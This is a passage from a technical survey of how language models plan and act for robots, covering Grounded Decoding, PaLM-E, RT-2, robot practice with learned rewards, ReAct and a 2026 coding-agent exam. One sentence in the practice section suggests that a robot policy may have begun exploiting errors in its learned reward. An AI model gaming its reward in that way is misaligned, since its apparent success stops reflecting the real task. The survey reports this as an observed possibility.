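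The amount of detail in the feedback also matters. *AsgardBench* (2026), which tests household planning from images, reports that GPT-4o succeeded 21.3% of the time with no feedback, 23.4% in the standard setting and 41.2% with detailed feedback. Newer models did far better in the standard setting, with GPT-5.2 at 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 76.5%. When the benchmark replaced images with text, these two fell to 25.0% and 36.1%, which suggests that a text-only description of a room can leave out a lot.

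Larger models also seem to ignore feedback less often. In VirtualHome, *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) found that a model with 4 billion parameters immediately repeated a failed request 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.3% for one with 27 billion. Among runs that included a failure, the smaller model eventually succeeded in 5.4% and the larger in 37.9%. However, a model that avoids exact repetition can still fail to recover. Another model repeated only 4.6% of its failed requests but often got stuck in longer loops, such as turning back and forth between two views.

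Inner Monologue's fixed library of skills has held up less well than its use of feedback. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) reran the method as a baseline for ARCHITECT, a system that uses a person's spoken or written guidance to build robot policies. Inner Monologue generally beat Code as Policies, in which a language model writes the robot's control program once, but it didn't beat ARCHITECT on any task. A planner that can only choose among existing skills can repeat a bad grasp or avoid it, but it can't improve it.

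Naouali, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VLCP*, applied the feedback loop at this lower level. They had a frozen GPT-5.5 write a short control program for a simulated arm, then rewrite it every 50 time steps using new camera images and measurements. The system completed 20 of 57 tasks (35.1%), compared with two (3.5%) when it was limited to one program per task. Later programs recovered from 27.3% of failed grasps.

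The test ran each task only once and took the objects' positions directly from the simulator, so it avoided much of the perception problem that Inner Monologue had left open. The loop was also slow, since a typical rewrite took almost 19 seconds and a full run needed about ten rewrites. Xia recalled on TalkRL that SayCan took about three seconds to choose a skill, which then ran for around 30 seconds, so planning rarely delayed the robot.

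## From frozen planners to trained robot models and general agents

The planners of 2022 got their information about the robot and the room from outside the language model, through a list of admissible actions, value functions, or reports that a detector or a person added to the prompt. Mordatch's later robotics papers brought this information first into the choice of each word and then into the model's own input and training.

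### Grounding each word as the planner writes it

A prompt can leave out much of what matters to a robot. A robot may see a can but be unable to reach it, and an arm can't pick up a block that has another block on top of it. *Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) used examples like these to argue that describing the scene in words is often not enough. Mordatch was one of the paper's 11 authors.

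Decoding is the process of turning a language model's probabilities into text, one token at a time. Grounded Decoding keeps the model frozen but multiplies each token's probability by a second score, which depends on the robot and its surroundings:

p(w<sub>1:N</sub> | s, i) ∝ ∏<sub>n</sub> p<sub>LLM</sub>(w<sub>n</sub> | w<sub>1:n−1</sub>, i) × p<sub>G</sub>(w<sub>1:n</sub> | s)

Here w<sub>n</sub> is the nth token, i is the instruction and s is the current state. The grounding function p<sub>G</sub> rates how well the words so far fit that state. It can be a learned value function, an object detector or a hand-written rule, and several grounding functions can be multiplied together. The simplest version takes the token with the highest product, adds it to the step and repeats until the step is complete. A low-level policy then carries out the step.

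Only the language model receives the instruction, and only the grounding function receives the state of the room. Multiplying their outputs is justified if the instruction and the state are independent, both overall and for any given plan, and if all plans are equally likely beforehand. Independence holds only approximately, since people tend to ask for things that are in the room.

In some of the simulated tabletop tasks, a safety rule gave a score near zero to any step that mentioned a knife or a red box. Suppose the task is to pack a picnic box and the planner has written "pick up the". With invented numbers, two candidates for the next word might score as follows:

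| Next word | Language model | Within the arm's abilities | Safety rule | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "knife" | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.00036 |
| "apple" | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 |

The planner outputs "apple", although the language model alone would have given "knife" a higher probability. Mordatch's first planner would have completed the phrase "pick up the knife" and then matched it to the admissible action closest in meaning, which would still have involved the knife. Grounded Decoding also doesn't need a list of admissible actions, provided the low-level policy accepts free-form commands. However, its grounding function has to score unfinished commands. "Pick up" should score well if the arm can pick up anything, and the score should depend on the object only once the command names one.

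Experiments in simulated mazes tested fairly directly what grounding adds, because one baseline was an ungrounded language-model planner like the one in Mordatch's first paper. On the hardest mazes, which took more than 100 steps and came with vague instructions, grounding raised the success rate from 54% to 78%, or to 88% with beam search, which keeps several partial steps instead of committing to the best token each time. On easy mazes, the ungrounded planner already succeeded 96% of the time.

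The gain in box packing was larger, from 11% to 79%, but harder to interpret. The safety rules and personal preferences applied only during evaluation and reached the planner through the grounding functions, so the ungrounded planner apparently had no way to follow them.

Grounded Decoding's advantage over SayCan was efficiency. SayCan succeeded in 64% of trials, compared with 60% for Grounded Decoding with beam search and 50% for the simplest version. But SayCan has to score every skill on its list, and it used about 114 times as many tokens as the simplest version.

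On a real kitchen robot, Huang and colleagues let the language model turn on an object detector by writing an opening bracket while it reasoned about a request. This method produced correct plans for 58% of requests that didn't name the object, such as "bring me the fruit", compared with 33% for SayCan. Both methods produced correct plans for 85% of requests that named the object.

It was still unclear whether one grounding function could work in many different settings. The team also thought that a single model for both language and grounding might have an advantage over combining two models, and cited PaLM-E as an example of a single model.

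### One model for words, images and movement

Driess, Xia and colleagues, again including Mordatch, introduced PaLM-E in March 2023. They converted camera images and measurements of the robot's state into the same kind of vectors that represent words inside a language model, so one prompt could combine images, measurements and text. Training on general image-and-text data as well as robot data produced better robot planning than training on robot data alone. PaLM-E still output text and relied on low-level policies for movement, much as the planners of 2022 had.

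Brohan, Brown and colleagues, including Mordatch, removed that division with RT-2, published in July 2023. They split each range of movement into discrete values and assigned the values to tokens, so a model trained on images and text could output movements the same way it output words. This made RT-2 an early vision-language-action model. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) credit RT-2 with performing familiar motions, such as picking up and placing, in new contexts. They distinguish this from learning a new motion, which RT-2's training did not provide for.

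### Learning from practice

RT-2 learned by behavioural cloning, that is, by imitating recorded demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that adding demonstrations could improve performance very little. On real robots that push blocks around a table, RT-2-style policies succeeded about 62–63% of the time, whether trained on 20% or 80% of the available data.

The team therefore had the robots practise. Mordatch and Pannag Sanketi supervised the work equally. The team finished the project in April 2024, but the paper didn't appear until September 2025.

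Practice by reinforcement learning requires a reward, and writing one by hand for every task is slow. Ghasemipour and colleagues started from PaLI, a model with 3 billion parameters that takes images and text, and trained it on demonstrations to do two things. Given an image and a goal, it had to output the demonstrator's next action and predict how many time steps remained until the goal. If d(o, g) is the predicted number of steps from observation o to goal g, the reward for an action is

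r = d(o<sub>t</sub>, g) − d(o<sub>t+1</sub>, g)

If the prediction falls from 20 steps to 17 after an action, the reward is 3. If the robot then drops the object and the prediction jumps to 30, the reward is −13. When the prediction becomes very small, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it.

The prediction resembles SayCan's value function, but it estimates the time remaining instead of the chance of success. It also replaces Inner Monologue's separate success detector, since the robot model itself now provides the success signal. A frozen copy of the model makes the predictions while another copy practises, so the standard doesn't shift as the policy changes. Ghasemipour and colleagues found predicting the time remaining much more reliable than training the model to give a yes-or-no judgment of success.

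Practice helped in every setting they tried. These are four of the results:

| Task | Before practice | After practice | Amount of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks, simulated | 45% | 75% | 10% more robot time |
| Pushing blocks, real | 62–63% | 87–88% | about 3% more episodes |
| Simulated blocks, after training on real ones | 22% | 59% | about 3% more episodes |
| Pushing a banana, real | 63% | 85% | about 8 hours on two robots |

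In the first of these tests, collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised the success rate only from 45% to 60%. Practice also needed less human work, because one person could watch three or four real robots for about 20 hours, stepping in when a block fell off the table or a station needed shuffling.

The best evidence of a new skill is how the policy learned to push a banana. The robot's training data contained only blocks, and a banana tends to spin when pushed in the wrong place, but during practice the policy came to push it at the middle or the tips. The model's earlier training on images and text together also helped it judge progress. When the team computed rewards with a version that had learned images and text only separately, the resulting policies were worse, even with four times as many demonstrations.

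The predictions were limited by what the images showed. In a simulated task of inserting a peg into a socket, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg was all the way in, so the team added a bonus based on the simulator's true state. Demonstrations may also contain few serious failures, which makes the predictions less reliable when one occurs. Practising for too long could lower the success rate again, perhaps because the policy had begun to exploit errors in the reward.

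These tasks were all short. For longer ones, Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that a planner could call the learned skills and use the predicted number of steps remaining to decide when to start the next one. This would again separate the planner from the low-level policy. Someone would first have to mark where each skill begins and ends in the training data.

Google DeepMind's current robots have a similar split. The reasoning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model controls the movement, as Parada describes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026). Parada announced the company's newest action model on 10 November 2026 in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*.

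### From robot planners to general agents

Other researchers kept the language model frozen and changed what it could write between actions. In October 2022, Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced ReAct, in which the model repeatedly writes out its reasoning, takes an action and receives an observation of the result. They used it to answer questions with Wikipedia and to do household tasks, and described it as building on Inner Monologue's closed loop.

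Yao and colleagues compared the two approaches in ALFWorld, a text-based household game. The best ReAct prompt completed 71% of the games, and the best prompt in the style of Inner Monologue completed 53%. They wrote the second prompt themselves and limited its reasoning to the goal and the current sub-goal, so the result isn't a test of the original robot system. They reported that this prompt often led to mistakes about when a sub-goal was finished or what should come next, because it lacked reasoning that broke down the overall goal, and that it also lacked common-sense reasoning about where an object was likely to be.

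*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from the group Grid Robotics, cites Inner Monologue as an existing system that implements part of the loop in today's robot agents, without claiming that one led to the other. The paper also recommends more detailed feedback than Inner Monologue's yes or no. An agent should check whether the robot accepted a command, whether the movement ended, whether the physical effect holds and whether the user has what they asked for. A robot may grasp a cup and then lose it on the way to the table, so a record of the grasp isn't enough to confirm that the cup is still in the gripper.

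According to the same paper, GPT-6 Astra outperformed trained policies on many robotics benchmarks in an early evaluation, without fine-tuning for the tasks. But studies of the model differ in how much task knowledge they supply and how many actions they allow, so their results are hard to compare.

### Coding agents in control

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight coding agents under the same rules. Its authors include Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote Mordatch's first planning paper. The exam contains 1,156 tasks for 47 simulated robots, including household chores, untying a knot and playing football.

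An agent can control the robot directly instead of choosing from a fixed list of skills. It sends a few movements at a time and checks the sensors before sending more. It can also write a program that controls the robot, or train a policy and use that.

In the Standard setting, the agent has only the robot's sensors and normally can't reset the scene, though the simulation pauses while it reasons. In the Privileged setting, it can read the full state of the simulator and reset without limit. The Realtime setting is like Standard, but the simulation keeps running. These are the four agents with the highest Standard scores on the exam's core set of hard tasks:

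| Model | Standard, 456 tests | Privileged, 391 tests | Realtime, 54 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0% | 59.3% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1% | 42.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 37.6% | 7.4% |

The columns cover different sets of tasks. On the 391 tasks that have both a Standard and a Privileged test, GPT-6 Astra solved 30% with sensors only. Its Standard score also varied with the software around the model, from 34% in OpenAI's Codex to 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

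To find out what the agent was missing, Wang and colleagues added two features of the Privileged setting to the Standard one. Both helped, but unlimited resets helped more than knowing the exact state of every object. In these runs, GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of the 391 tasks with neither feature, 45% with exact object states, 53% with unlimited resets and 68% with both.

The difference was clearest at stages that need precision, such as fitting parts together. GPT-6 Astra had failed at such a stage in 91 tests. A repeat run without exact object states or resets solved 19% of them. Exact object states raised this only to 21%, while resets raised it to 36%. When Claude Opus 5.5 had to fit the front guard onto a fan, it held the guard 36 to 39 degrees off the fan's axis, but the fit allowed only 5 degrees. Pushing harder only moved the whole fan.

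In 65% of the 264 Standard tests with a single most common point of failure, attempts most often failed at the first stage of the task. Across the Standard and Privileged settings, agents failed at 66% of the stages they reached that involved changing a material, such as wiping, 45% of those that involved moving the robot's body, such as walking, and 20% of those that involved mechanisms, such as doors. Other coding agents assigned these labels. Each kind of stage also occurs mostly with particular robots, so the kind of stage may not be the cause of the failures.

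Agents changed their approach to suit the conditions. In a sample of attempts, they controlled the robot directly in 61% of Standard attempts but used a program in 97% of Realtime attempts, where the robot's surroundings can change while the model reasons. They rarely trained a policy, except in a football match where Wang and colleagues supplied a graphics processor, a training library and an example. With sensors only, every win in that match came from a trained policy. None of the agents that wrote a walking gait by hand won.

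These scores are not comparable with those of 2022, when animations or ready-made skills supplied the movement. The agents in the exam have to produce the movement themselves, and a separate program checks the physical result. Wang and colleagues also made the core set hard on purpose, leaving out tasks they considered easy and most of those that another model, GPT-6 Luna, had solved in a first screening. Each agent had one attempt per test, and all scores come from simulation.
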